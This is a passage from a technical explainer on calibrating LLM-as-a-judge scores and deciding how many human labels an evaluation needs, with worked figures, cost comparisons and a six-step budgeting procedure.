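In the data Sood examined, β was 4.26 for scores between 0 and 1. With that value, A has a probability of about 0.605 of winning when its margin is 0.1, and 0.894 when its margin is 0.5. Suppose the judge puts A ahead by 0.1 on 60% of questions and behind by 0.5 on the other 40%. Counting wins gives A a win rate of 60%, but the calibrated win rate is only about 41%, because A's wins are much less certain than its losses.

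Sood's evidence comes from 480 answers scored by GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, with GPT-5's scores as the trusted labels. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.39, partly because the judge gave 61% of the answers exactly 0.85. When the judge gave two answers different scores, it agreed with GPT-5 about which was better in 73.6% of cases. However, most of these pairs were answers to different questions.

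A smaller test used 49 pairs of answers to the same questions. The judge tied on 23 of them and was right on 22 of the other 26, or 84.6%. But 18 of those 26 pairs included a model told to be unhelpful, and the judge got all 18 right. It was right on only four of the remaining eight. Sood also doesn't compare any calibrated win rates with the true ones, so we don't yet know how well the method works on models of similar quality.

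Calibration saves labels because several models can share one curve, but the curve may not fit a new model. If a model writes unusually polished answers, the judge's margin may exaggerate its quality. Landesberg and Narayan therefore label a small sample from each model and check whether the calibrated scores are right on average. In their test with five models, the curve fitted on one model worked for three others but was off by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale for the fifth, which was deliberately unhelpful.

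Using labels for 5% of the first model's answers, the method ordered 99% of model pairs correctly and cost one-fourteenth as much as labelling every answer. This is consistent with the factor-of-two limit, because that limit compares a judge plus labels with the same number of labels alone and assumes that the evaluator estimates the judge's bias separately for each model.

### Deciding how many labels to buy

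How many labels are needed depends on the precision required and on how often the judge agrees with them. The steps below continue the example in which the judge disagreed with 30 of 200 labels and A's corrected win rate was 54%.

1. Choose the smallest difference that matters. To detect a win rate of 54% with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the standard error must be at most 4 / (1.645 + 0.842) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.
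2. Label a random pilot sample of about 200 questions, run the judge on the same questions and calculate ρ². In the example it is 0.49.
3. Calculate how many labels are needed. If verdicts are plentiful, the number is Var(label) × (1 − ρ²) / (standard error)², which gives about 490. With only 2,000 unlabelled questions it is about 600, and without a judge about 960.
4. Compare the costs. At $5 per label, reducing 960 labels to 600 saves $1,800. At the mid-range prices used earlier, generating the extra answers and judging every pair in both orders costs less than $40.
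5. Compare the budget with the sources of uncertainty. According to Landesberg and Narayan, the best split is the one where the labels' share of the budget equals the share of the variance that comes from the labelled sample.
6. Check the correction on every new model before relying on it.

In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, which labelled 5% of the answers, about 90% of the variance came from the calibration. Although a label cost 16 times as much as a judge's score, labels took up only about 44% of the budget for a single model. Spending more on labels would therefore have reduced the variance more than spending more on scores.

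Adding a judge to human labels is only sometimes worthwhile. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that the advantage over human labels alone is greatest when the true score is near 50% and the judge is accurate. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) adds that the advantage also depends on how unevenly the judge's errors are spread. If a judge is reliable on history but often wrong on mathematics, the evaluator should label a larger share of the mathematics questions and weight each subject's result by its share of the whole set.

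Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that an evaluator who only wants to know which model is better may not need a precise win rate. With their stopping rule, the evaluator can stop collecting human verdicts once the rule finds a winner.

The choice between golden answers and human verdicts matters most when there are many models. Twelve models form 66 matchups, so collecting 600 human verdicts per matchup would require 39,600 verdicts in total. Golden answers for 600 questions would be enough to mark all twelve models.
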